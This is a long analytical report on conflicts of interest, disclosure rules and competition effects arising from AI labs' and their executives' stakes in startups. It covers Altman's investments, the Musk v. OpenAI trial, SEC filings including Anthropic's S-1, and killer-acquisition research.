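The duty of loyalty still applies, and the statute protects directors' balancing decisions only if those decisions are informed and disinterested. Fan and Nguyen also ask who could enforce the public benefit. In Delaware, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty if they own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company is listed, $2 million of its shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent.

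A nonprofit parent adds stricter rules about personal gain. Directors of a tax-exempt charity can't take a share of its earnings (Fortune, 2026). In its tax return for 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit said that it governed the operating companies, which were legally bound to pursue its mission.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general required OpenAI to put its mission first in safety and security decisions, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed OpenAI's original plan. The group regrets that the requirement doesn't explicitly cover other decisions in which commercial interests might conflict with the mission. The requirement probably wouldn't cover an ordinary investment in a startup.

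### Altman's control of the Startup Fund

Sam Altman controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund through his ownership of it, but according to OpenAI he had no financial interest in it. He raised the fund's money and made its investment decisions until control passed to Ian Hathaway in March 2024, Hu reported for Reuters in *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*.

If OpenAI's statement is right, Altman couldn't profit directly when the fund's companies did well. He could in principle have used the fund to support startups he owned personally, but there is no public evidence that he did.

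The arrangement also created a problem for OpenAI unrelated to profit, because Altman's control of the fund didn't depend on his job. If the board's decision to fire him in November 2023 had stood, a former chief executive would have controlled a fund that carried OpenAI's name. Fan and Nguyen call Altman's dual role the most troubling part of the structure. They also argue that the fund's outside investors could push startups to deploy AI too quickly, but give no example.

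Altman also ran his own venture firm, Hydrazine Capital. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) reports that the firm launched its fourth fund in March 2023 and that the university's endowment put in $75 million. The endowment had also invested in OpenAI and in the OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman was therefore running a company whose business could affect the return an investor expected from his private fund.

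### What the board knew in 2023

The directors who fired Altman said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they didn't publicly accuse him of profiting from a particular deal. Jin and Clark (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* that some of these directors thought he had disclosed too little about his startups for them to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

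OpenAI gave a different account that December. A spokeswoman told Mathews that Altman was open with the board about his occasional investments and followed a process for managing conflicts. Earlier that year, Altman had said his approach was to avoid anything directly at issue with his company and to "disclose everything".

The law firm WilmerHale then investigated Altman's removal for a committee of the new board. It found a breakdown of trust between him and the old board, and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the old board had not removed him over concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. The findings Fan and Nguyen quote don't cover whether Altman had disclosed enough about his own investments, so they neither confirm nor refute the Journal's account.

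OpenAI said in March 2024 that it was strengthening its conflict of interest policy. Jin and Clark report that the new board also created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, but that OpenAI never disclosed the policy's details. Outsiders therefore can't tell what Altman has to report or when he must leave a discussion.

OpenAI has described how it handled a few deals. When it licensed content from Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. It gave a similar account in October 2025 when it bought Software Applications, in which a fund associated with Altman had a passive stake. These statements suggest that a review process exists but don't show what the reviewers knew or whether they have ever rejected a deal.

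### Merge Labs and Helion

In January 2026 OpenAI invested in the seed round of Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that Altman had co-founded. The round raised about $250 million. A co-founder has more at stake than a passive shareholder, because the company's success also affects their reputation. Overpayment is also hard to detect in a seed round, since there is no earlier price to compare. The outside investors provided some check on the price, though they may have been willing to pay more to invest alongside OpenAI.

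The proposal for OpenAI to invest in Helion, a fusion company, drew far more criticism. Altman has owned shares in Helion since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021. Jin and Clark report that he asked OpenAI to lead a funding round after Helion had fallen behind on its promises and begun to run short of cash. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) quotes their report as putting the proposed investment at roughly $500 million and the valuation at about $35 billion. Helion's last known valuation, from January 2025, was $5.4 billion.

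At that price, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4 percent of Helion and set a new value for all the other shares. A court filing later put Altman's stake at $1.7 billion. If that figure was based on the $5.4 billion valuation, the new price would have raised the stake's value on paper to about $11 billion. As lead investor, OpenAI would normally have negotiated the price itself and could not have relied on an unrelated investor to do it.

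Altman also had little to lose directly if OpenAI overpaid, because he held no direct equity in the company. Jin and Clark trace this to OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit. The arrangement kept him from profiting directly from OpenAI, but it also gave him less financial reason to protect the company from a bad deal.

The proposal is not known to have led to an investment. Jin and Clark's account relies partly on unnamed people and doesn't establish that the price was too high or that Altman broke any rule. They also report that he sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket company in which he holds shares through Hydrazine.

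A conflict can arise even if the lab spends nothing. According to one of Jin and Clark's sources, Altman asked SoftBank to take part in Helion's financing while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. A company in that position might invest to please the chief executive and expect something in return. No public evidence shows that SoftBank got better terms from OpenAI as a result.

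### What came out at the trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went to trial in spring 2026. Musk alleged that they had obtained his donations by promising a nonprofit and then built a business to enrich themselves.

Brockman testified on May 4 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). He also owned shares in Helion and in the chipmaker Cerebras, including while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy Cerebras. In 2017 Altman had given him a share, then worth $10 million, in the family office that manages Altman's personal wealth.

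Musk's lawyers argued that these ties compromised Brockman's independence. They had a 2017 email in which Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, warned that the gift could give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". That was the opinion of a Musk employee, and Brockman didn't accept the description when asked whether he was loyal to Altman. But his holdings matter regardless of his loyalty, because if Altman left a discussion about Helion and Brockman took over, the person making the decision could still gain from it.

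However, Brockman's much larger stake in OpenAI gives him a reason to be careful. He owned roughly 3.5 percent of the company, based on the valuation of about $850 billion that the Journal used, so he would bear about $3.5 million of every $100 million it wasted.

*OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, describes a court filing that lists Altman's stakes in companies that have deals with OpenAI. He made some of the investments before he joined OpenAI and others while there.

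| Company | Executive with a disclosed stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Altman ($1.7 billion); Brockman | Reported investment proposal; talks about working together |
| Stripe | Altman ($633 million) | Payments in ChatGPT |
| Retro Biosciences | Altman ($258 million) | Joint work on an AI model for designing proteins |
| Cerebras | Altman; Brockman | Sells chips to OpenAI |
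| Reddit | Altman, who had sold by the end of 2025 | Licenses content to OpenAI |

Altman acknowledged in testimony that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power, according to GeekWire. He had done that work while chairing Helion's board, which he left in March 2026 because the two companies were looking to work together. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had used his position at OpenAI to increase the value of his personal investments. Outlook Business reports that the proceedings covered whether his stakes in OpenAI's partners could conflict with its decisions. Even if Altman only suggested the Helion investment and left others to evaluate it, he would have chosen which company they evaluated.

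The nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The holdings are on the court record, but no court has decided whether they led to a breach of duty.

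### The House inquiry

On May 8, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman. Comer asked for a briefing from an officer who oversees OpenAI's audit committee, all documents about that committee, and all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. He set a deadline of May 22.

Comer's letter is a request, not a subpoena, and it makes no finding against Altman. Its account of his conduct relies on news reports, including the Journal's statement that some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the Helion deal because they feared their messages might end up in court. The committee wants to know whether money from nonprofits is inflating the value of companies in which executives have an interest. The Helion proposal fits that concern only loosely, because by 2026 nearly all of OpenAI's money came from investors and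 customers rather than donors, although its nonprofit still owned a large part of the company.

No response from OpenAI is public, but companies often answer such letters privately. Six Republican state attorneys general also asked the SEC to investigate allegations that Altman had pressed OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owned, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. They warned that self-dealing could harm state pension funds and people who would own OpenAI through index funds. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it did not act.

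### Conflicts at other labs

Much less is known about executives' private portfolios at other labs, partly because none of them has faced a similar trial. The known cases also involve different kinds of conflict.

At xAI, the conflicts of interest come from Musk's control of several companies. Fan and Nguyen describe how he recruited Tesla employees for xAI and diverted Nvidia chips from Tesla to xAI and to his social media company, X. Tesla shareholders sued him in 2024, arguing that he had taken an AI opportunity that belonged to Tesla. In March 2025 xAI bought X in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Musk controlled both companies, and Fan and Nguyen report that he was xAI's only director, so xAI had no disinterested director to approve the deal.

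Under Google's published code of conduct, employees should avoid investing in competitors or business partners if the investment might cause them to act against Google's interests, or appear to. In judging this, they should consider the size of the investment and whether they can influence Google's dealings with the company. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, personally invested in World Labs, a startup that, like Google DeepMind, builds models of three-dimensional worlds. His investment doesn't show a breach of the code, since Google may have approved it.

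The conflicts that Fan and Nguyen discuss at Anthropic mostly concern personal ties and beliefs. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who left OpenAI's board in 2021 because of her role at Anthropic. Anthropic's board has also included a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm with investments in other startups. The trustees described in Anthropic's stock market filing have no financial interest in the company, so its share price shouldn't influence their choice of directors. But a trustee or director could still own part of a startup that Anthropic wanted to fund.

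OpenAI has used a similarly narrow test of independence. Fan and Nguyen quote its statement that independent directors hold no equity in OpenAI, a test that still allows them to hold stakes in its customers or competitors. One such director, Adam D'Angelo, runs Quora. Fan and Nguyen consider Quora's chat platform, Poe, a competitor to ChatGPT, though D'Angelo has disputed this. Reid Hoffman took a stricter approach and left the board in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments.

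### Would a safety committee help?

Fan and Nguyen propose that states require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety, with three independent directors who have expertise in the subject. The committee would recommend safety rules to the board and arrange regular audits. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies.

Such a committee might stop a lab from releasing an unsafe model because a large investor wanted it quickly. It would do little about executives' private investments, because AI safety experts would have no particular reason to review the price of a fusion company. OpenAI already has a safety and security committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. An audit committee that could reject deals and see every executive's list of holdings would address the problem more directly.

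### Recusal, blind trusts, outside valuations and bans

Recusal means that a conflicted executive takes no part in a decision. It works best when the conflict is rare and the executive can leave before anyone starts to discuss the deal. It is less practical for a chief executive who spends much of his time securing energy and owns a large stake in an energy company. Employees may know what their boss hopes they will decide, even if he isn't in the room. To be effective, recusal has to cover proposing a deal as well as voting on it, and the people who decide in the executive's place can't own shares in the same company.

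In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages an executive's investments without telling the executive what it buys or sells. This suits listed shares, which the trustee can quickly replace with others. A founder who puts Helion shares into a trust still knows they are there, and the trustee may not find a buyer for years. According to Jin and Clark, Altman has also pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan line of credit, so the value of those shares affects how much he can borrow.

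An independent valuation can stop a lab from paying far too much. But estimates for a young startup vary widely, and an appraiser chosen by management may favor the high end. A stronger rule would let the lab invest in an executive's company only if an unrelated investor led the round and put in substantial money on the same terms. Under either method, the lab would still have to decide whether it should buy the shares.

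A ban on personal investing is simpler to enforce. Jin and Clark write that boards of public companies typically bar top executives from taking significant stakes in outside ventures and pay them partly in shares so they gain when the company does. A lab could still let executives own broad funds they don't manage.

The best argument against a ban is that investing made some founders good at their jobs. Altman gained contacts and practice in judging young businesses by running the startup accelerator Y Combinator and building a portfolio of hundreds of companies. But most of this benefit comes from experience, which founders keep after they stop investing. Forcing them to sell everything, though, might drive them to a competitor or make them accept a poor price for shares that few people can buy. A reasonable compromise would let them keep old stakes after full disclosure but bar them from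 buying new ones in the lab's suppliers, customers or likely investments.

For agent startups, the rules would also need to cover favors that cost the lab little. A $500 million investment will probably reach the board, but an executive could give a startup they partly own early access to a model, free credits or priority over its competitors when capacity is short. A conflict policy that applies only to investments and large purchases would not cover these favors.

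## What must labs disclose about their stakes, and what do they disclose?

No general US rule requires a privately owned lab to publish a list of the companies it has invested in. Outsiders sometimes learn of a stake from a filing made for another purpose, such as raising money or listing on a stock exchange. A lab may also have to notify competition authorities of a large purchase, but those notices are confidential.

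### Filings in which a stake can appear

| Document | Who files it, and when | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form D | A company or fund that raises money privately under the most common exemption, within 15 days of the first sale | Amount sold, number of investors, names of directors and executives | Investors' names, share price, valuation |
| Form ADV | A firm that manages investment funds, every year | Each fund's gross assets, number of owners and auditor | The companies each fund has invested in |
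| Form S-1, which contains the prospectus | A company preparing to sell shares to the public | Audited accounts, large shareholders, deals with insiders, major contracts | Most small holdings in other companies |
| Forms 10-K and 10-Q | A listed company, every year and every quarter | Updated accounts; the yearly report also covers insiders' deals | Most small holdings in other companies |

A startup can lawfully avoid filing Form D by using an exemption that requires no notice. Until the SEC revised the form in 2008, filers had to name any person or company that owned 10 percent or more of a class of shares. A lab's investment now appears on the form only indirectly, for example if the startup lists one of the lab's executives as a director.

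Managers that advise only venture funds file a shorter version of Form ADV, and its figures can be hard to reconcile with those on Form D. Non-GAAP's *OpenAI Startup Fund: GP Hallucination* reports that the fund listed 14 investors on its Form D in May 2023 but 742 beneficial owners on its Form ADV two months earlier. Some of the 14 may have been vehicles that pooled many people's money, but the newsletter found no explanation in the filings.

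State records can add to the confusion. California's business register listed a company called Vespers Inc. as the manager of the fund's general partner from April to August 2023, while the fund's May Form D named Sam Altman as the manager. State offices often accept such filings without checking who signed them.

### When the accounts name a holding

A listed company must publish accounts, but whether those accounts name a particular startup depends mostly on how much influence the company has over it and how large the holding is.

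| The company's position | Usual accounting | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Control, normally more than half of the votes | It adds the startup's assets, debts and sales to its own | No separate investment; a list of subsidiaries may name the startup |
| Significant influence, presumed from 20 percent of the votes | It reports its share of the startup's profit or loss | The startup's name and the percentage held, if the holding is material |
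| Less influence | It uses market value, or cost adjusted for write-downs and new share prices | Usually one total for many holdings, without names |

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The test sets no fixed percentage, but it compares a stake with the whole company. If OpenAI had put $25 million into Isara, the stake would have cost 0.002 percent of OpenAI's reported $1.25 trillion valuation. Even if OpenAI were a listed company, it could probably leave Isara's name out of its accounts.

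Alphabet's filings show that a company can leave even a large holding unnamed. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's November 10 prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings. Alphabet attributed its investment gains "largely" to a private company it didn't name, and it described its cloud customer Anthropic only as a private company. If Alphabet doesn't have to name Anthropic, it is unlikely to name the startups in GV's portfolio.

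The newsletter counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data center hosts. The two sides named each other in only four. Akamai, which sells cloud services, named Anthropic as a customer that had committed about $11.6 billion over seven years, but Anthropic's prospectus didn't name Akamai.

Companies were more likely to name Anthropic if its contract was large relative to their own revenue. Akamai, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX all had contracts worth at least 39 percent of their revenue a year, and all named Anthropic in at least one filing. Alphabet and Microsoft, at 4.1 and 2.1 percent, did not. Amazon did name Anthropic, although its figure was only 1.5 percent. This pattern comes from seven companies' supply contracts, and Cape Fear Advisors couldn't test whether it holds for investments.

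Even when an investor names a holding, its value may be uncertain. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at about $79.44 per underlying share but its preferred stock at $56.40. It estimated a current market value for the notes but carried the preferred stock at the price from Anthropic's last funding round. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. If a startup doesn't raise another round, its shares can likewise stay at an old price for years.

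### Deals with insiders

A listed company must disclose a transaction of more than $120,000 if a related person has a direct or indirect material interest in it. Related persons include directors, executive officers, their immediate families, and anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of the company's voting shares. The company must also describe how it reviews such deals.

A startup doesn't become a related person just because a lab owns part of it. The rule is more useful if the startup goes public. Suppose a lab owns 6 percent of the startup's voting shares and sells it $100,000 of API access a month. The payments would pass the threshold in the second month, and the startup would have to disclose the arrangement.

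The rule also exempts an executive's interest that comes only from a seat on the other company's board, shares in that company, or both, as long as the lab's related persons together own less than 10 percent of it. A lab's chief executive with 9 percent of an agent startup could therefore approve a large purchase from it without the rule requiring disclosure. Accounting rules might still require disclosure if the deal were material.

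If OpenAI had been listed, it would probably have had to disclose an investment in Helion, the fusion company that Altman part-owns. His $1.7 billion stake would be about 31 percent of Helion at its January 2025 valuation. His $633 million stake in Stripe, a much larger company, is well below 10 percent, so the exception could apply.

The definition leaves out even very large investors if their shares carry no votes. As Cape Fear Advisors points out, Amazon and Google therefore fall outside the parts of Anthropic's prospectus that cover major shareholders and related persons, although other parts describe their holdings and contracts.

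### What outsiders can find out about Isara

The Isara round became public through a newspaper report. A Form D, if Isara filed one, could confirm how much it had raised and from how many investors, but not that OpenAI was among them.

Isara's charter might be more informative. US corporations file their charters with the state where they incorporate, and anyone can usually buy a copy for a small fee. A venture-backed startup's charter normally gives the original price of each series of preferred shares, the maximum number of shares the company may issue, and any vetoes held by a whole class or series. The price could help determine whether Isara's $650 million valuation included the new money. But a charter doesn't normally list the shareholders, and investors often put their individual rights in separate private contracts.

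| Question | Where an outsider could look | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI invest? | Press reports and company statements | Isara reportedly named it as a backer |
| How much did the round raise? | Form D, if Isara filed one | $94 million, reportedly |
| What did a share cost, and what vetoes do the preferred shares carry? | Isara's charter | Not reported |
| How much did OpenAI pay, and what percentage did it get? | No routine public filing | Less than 14.5 percent from this round |
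| Did OpenAI or a fund buy the shares? | No filing that reliably shows it | Unknown |
| Does OpenAI have a board seat or special rights? | Form D for a director; the charter for some rights | Unknown |
| Does Isara have a supply agreement with OpenAI? | No routine public filing | Unknown |

A lawsuit could reveal more about labs' stakes. Court documents confirmed Google's roughly 14 percent stake in Anthropic, according to Fortune, and the Musk trial revealed Altman's holdings. But disclosure of this kind depends on someone suing and on the judge leaving the relevant documents unsealed.

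### Does a fund with only OpenAI's money file less?

So far, OpenAI's second fund has filed much the same notice as the first. VCBeast found a Form D for the $400 million offering, and the fund's manager would normally have to add the fund to its Form ADV. Neither form would name the startups in either fund.

The second fund removes one possible source of information. Outside investors sometimes have disclosure duties of their own. For example, the University of Michigan's endowment invested in the first fund, and journalists can request records from a public university. If OpenAI is the only investor in the second fund, no outsider receives its reports.

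OpenAI could file even less if it bought shares directly with its own cash, because it would need neither a fund nor a fund manager. The startup would then be responsible for filing Form D.

This would change if OpenAI went public. It would probably have to include the second fund in its accounts because OpenAI supplies all of that fund's money, whereas outsiders own the first fund's investments. Investors could then see the total value of OpenAI's holdings, though probably not the name of every startup.

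### What going public revealed about Anthropic

Before Anthropic went public, its purchases of computing power appeared in its suppliers' filings. SpaceX's prospectus listed a contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, but Amazon and Google reported their larger deals with the company only as part of combined totals, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It released the public version on October 26, so SEC staff had the documents for almost five months before the public did, and investors had them for 24 days before the shares began trading.

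Later versions added missing information. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an early November amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, listed 825 million shares for sale at an expected price of $70 to $78.

Anthropic's filing discloses far more about who invests in Anthropic than about its own investments in other companies. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the final prospectus shows that seven suppliers agreed to invest $26.0 billion in Anthropic, for 313 million shares at $83 each. The 33 exhibits that Rijo describes include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no contract under which Anthropic buys shares in a startup. They also include a list of subsidiaries, which wouldn't cover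 minority stakes.

Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire, an AI research startup, in 2025. It would have had little reason to name Goodfire in the filing, because it took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The filing is not known to reveal any stake in an agent startup, but Anthropic could own dozens of $1 million stakes without having to name them.

Anthropic may also hold a $1.128 billion warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, linked to an unnamed company that leases assets to others. Cape Fear Advisors found the warrant, and the newsletter's description suggests, but does not state, that it belongs to Anthropic. If Anthropic does hold it, the warrant is worth more than a thousand times what the company paid for its Goodfire shares.

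Anthropic blacked out the revenue and capacity targets for its investors' funding, prices for groups of chips, and several prices at which investors can convert their notes into shares. It relied on Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, which lets a company leave out information that it treats as confidential and that isn't material. Since 2019, companies haven't had to ask the SEC first, though its staff can demand the full text.

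By using that rule, Anthropic took the position that the revenue targets aren't material, even though Google can tie $30 billion of funding to them. Anthropic can argue that investors already know the sum at stake and that publishing the exact targets would reveal its growth plans to competitors. If a lab had to publish its contract with an agent startup, it could probably use the same rule to hide the API price.

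OpenAI has made no comparable public filing. In June, it announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported the delay. In November, Greg Brockman said he expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI is not obliged to complete the IPO.

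### What labs disclose by choice

Labs and startups often announce investments because the publicity helps them both. GV and CapitalG list many of their companies on their websites, and Menlo Ventures names some Anthology companies in its updates. These lists rarely include the size of a stake or the date the fund sold it, and they may omit startups that aren't ready for publicity.

Announcements can be detailed about partners. Anthropic (2026) named Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs as its founding partners in a new company that helps businesses use Claude, along with five other backers. The sums came from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that Anthropic would put about $300 million into the $1.5 billion venture, according to Stocktwits' *IPO-Bound Anthropic Is Reportedly Teaming Up With Blackstone, Goldman Sachs*. If ownership is proportional to investment, Anthropic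 has about 20 percent, the level at which accounting rules begin to presume significant influence.

A lab's stake in a startup matters most to readers when the lab publishes something that could help the startup. If a lab reports that a coding agent scored well on a benchmark, readers should know whether the lab owns part of the company that makes the agent. There seems to be no systematic study of how often labs disclose such stakes in what they publish.

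A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shows why such connections matter. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to develop the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score. Readers needed to know about this payment for the same reason they need to know about a shareholding.

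Customer case studies raise a similar problem. FTC guidance on endorsements calls for advertisers to disclose unexpected connections that could affect how much readers trust the endorsement. A lab's stake in a startup that praises the lab's model could qualify, but the guidance wasn't written with these deals in mind.

Labs also comment on proposed rules that would affect their portfolio companies, and US agencies generally don't require them to list their investments in those comments. Federal courts are stricter, requiring a corporation in a civil case to name any publicly held corporation that owns 10 percent or more of its stock. An agent startup would therefore have to name Anthropic if Anthropic owned that much of it, but not OpenAI, which isn't publicly held.

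### Do AI transparency laws ask about ownership?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to publish a list of their investments. Whether a developer counts as large depends partly on its revenue, including that of its affiliates. Affiliates are companies linked by control, so a startup in which the developer holds an ordinary minority stake isn't an affiliate.

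New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, comes closer. As amended, it appears to require large developers to tell the state about their major owners, but that disclosure would not cover the developers' stakes in other companies.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. They have to identify themselves, but not the startups they hold shares in.

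### Would a public register work?

Britain already has something close to a public register of stakes. Private companies report their share issues, the prices of those shares and the names of their shareholders to Companies House, the official company register, where anyone can read the filings for free. If Isara were a British company, an outsider could probably look up how many shares OpenAI or its fund had bought.

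The US has moved in the other direction. A 2021 law required many companies to report their ultimate owners to the Treasury, but the database was never meant to be public, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted US companies. The law covered only people who owned at least 25 percent of a company or had substantial control over it, so it would have missed most labs' stakes anyway.

A register for frontier labs could list each AI company in which a lab, or a fund that carries its name, has invested. Each entry could give the legal owner of the stake and a range for its size, and show whether the lab has a board or observer seat and whether it also supplies the startup's model.

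The register would need a low ownership cutoff. OpenAI may own less than 4 percent of Isara, so a 5 percent cutoff could leave out the best-known case. Whatever the cutoff, the register would also need to include SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), such as those OpenAI offered to Y Combinator startups.

The strongest objection to disclosure is confidentiality. A list of investments could show a lab's competitors which technologies interest it, and an early startup may not want anyone to know it exists. Labs could publish each stake after six months and leave out prices, which would protect most short-term plans. British startups still raise venture capital under stricter rules, so a delayed list seems unlikely to drive investors away.

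Cost is a weaker objection, because a lab must already keep track of what it owns. If each register entry took $1,000 of legal work, listing all 169 startups in the Y Combinator offer would cost $169,000, or 0.05 percent of the $338 million in tokens offered. The cost could matter more to a small venture firm, but the register would apply only to frontier labs and the funds that carry their names.

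Labs could still get around the register by investing through a fund with a different name, or by giving a startup credits without taking shares. Readers might also overestimate the importance of a 1 percent stake, when a supplier with no shares can do more harm by cutting off access to a model. The register would still be worth its small cost, because customers, competitors and regulators could see which startups a lab has a financial reason to favor. They currently depend on announcements, leaks and lawsuits for that information.

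## Do these stakes help or harm competition?

Small stakes in agent startups probably affect competition less than the supply contracts and takeovers that sometimes accompany them. An investor with a few percent can't close a startup down, and its share of the profits rarely changes its incentives. Its money can still help a startup get started, and its early contact with the founders can help it buy the company later. Competition authorities see few of these deals because their rules mostly cover deals that involve control or large sums.

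### How a stake can help a new company compete

A lab's cash and credits can keep a startup running until it has many customers. Some startups would have found the money elsewhere, but an extra bidder still improves their terms. A company that raises $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $40 million gives investors a 20 percent stake. If competition between investors raises that valuation to $60 million, the stake falls to 14.3 percent.

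A minority stake also preserves competition that a takeover could end. When a lab buys a startup outright, customers lose an independent seller, and the lab can drop support for other labs' models.

In November 2024, during its search monopoly case against Google, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing a risk of unintended consequences, and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The reversal is only moderate evidence that such stakes help competition, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping its investor and the administration had changed between the two requests.

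### How a stake can weaken competition

A lab that owns part of a competitor gains less by taking its customers. In the earlier example, the lab gained $40 by winning a customer from the startup, which is its $60 profit minus $20 of lost API profit. A 10 percent stake would lower that gain to $36, because the lab would also lose a tenth of the startup's $40 profit. A 2 percent stake would lower it by only 80 cents. Selling API access therefore reduces the lab's incentive to compete far more than owning the shares does.

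The risk to other model makers may be more serious. The Information warned early on that OpenAI's investments could tie a generation of startups to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. A smaller lab would then have to persuade those startups to give up free credits and rework their products. If enough startups choose their investor's models, the smaller lab may never find the customers it needs to pay for its next model. Competition lawyers call this customer foreclosure. It is less likely if the startups use several models or shop around once the credits run out.

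Startups without a lab's backing can also lose out. In the earlier example, a lab gained by cutting off a portfolio company's competitor only if its stake exceeded one sixth. But a smaller favor, such as giving one startup a new model two weeks before its competitors, costs the lab almost nothing, so even a 2 percent stake could be reason enough to do it. The competitors might never find out.

A lab can also use small stakes to follow many startups cheaply, then bid for any that threaten its own products. The harm to competition would come from the takeover, and would be greatest if the lab bought a startup to shut its work down.

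### Do buyers shut down the projects they buy?

The best-known evidence comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They looked for overlap, meaning that the buyer already had a drug that targeted the same kind of disease through the same biological mechanism as the project it acquired.

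Any takeover can disrupt research, so the economists compared acquired projects with one another. A project had a 17.5 percent chance of recording a new development step in a given year if the buyer had no overlapping drug, and a 13.4 percent chance if it did, which is 23.4 percent lower.

To estimate from that gap how many projects were killed, they assumed that an overlapping buyer either stops a project or develops it as often as any other buyer would. On that assumption, 23.4 percent of the overlapping deals were killer acquisitions. Overlapping deals made up 22.7 percent of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3 percent of the total. A second method gave 7.4 percent.

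Consistent with that motive, the gap was wider when the buyer had more profit to protect, either because it faced little competition or because its patent had many years left. The suspicious deals also clustered just below the size at which US buyers must notify the authorities.

These percentages don't apply to agent startups, because a lab that shelves an agent can't stop other teams from building something similar. A drug project is usually one patented molecule, so a buyer who shelves it can keep everyone else from selling it. Most of an agent startup's employees could leave and build a similar agent themselves, although California does enforce noncompete agreements against owners who sell their business.

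A discontinued product is also weaker evidence of a killer acquisition in software. *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) examined 175 acquisitions by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft between 2015 and 2017. The buyers discontinued most of the products under their original names, but only one deal looked like a possible killer acquisition. In most cases the buyer seemed to want the technology or the staff for its own products.

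Both studies are about acquisitions. An investor with 4 percent of a startup can't end its main project, so this evidence matters for minority stakes only if such stakes make a later takeover more likely.

### What happened to Cursor

The OpenAI Startup Fund led Anysphere's $8 million seed round in October 2023, when the company's coding tool, Cursor, was about six months old. The investment did not tie Cursor to OpenAI's models. Cursor became popular in 2024 by using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *OpenAI looked at buying Cursor creator*, a CNBC report carried by NBC Connecticut.

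OpenAI approached Anysphere about a purchase in 2024 and again in early 2025, but the talks failed both times. Fortune (2025), citing TechCrunch, reported that Anysphere didn't want to be bought, even by OpenAI. OpenAI met with more than 20 AI coding companies and turned to Windsurf.

By then Cursor's suppliers were becoming its competitors. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex CLI that April. OpenAI announced two new models the same day, and Anysphere said both were already available in Cursor, so OpenAI was evidently willing to supply a competitor.

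Anysphere kept growing. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million by January 2025, and its annualized revenue from business customers reached about $2.6 billion by June 2026. Its valuation rose to $29.3 billion by the end of 2025, according to Oninvest.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with his AI lab, xAI, in February 2026. In April it announced that it had the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it (WTOP, 2026). The purchase closed on August 14, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, is now a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026).

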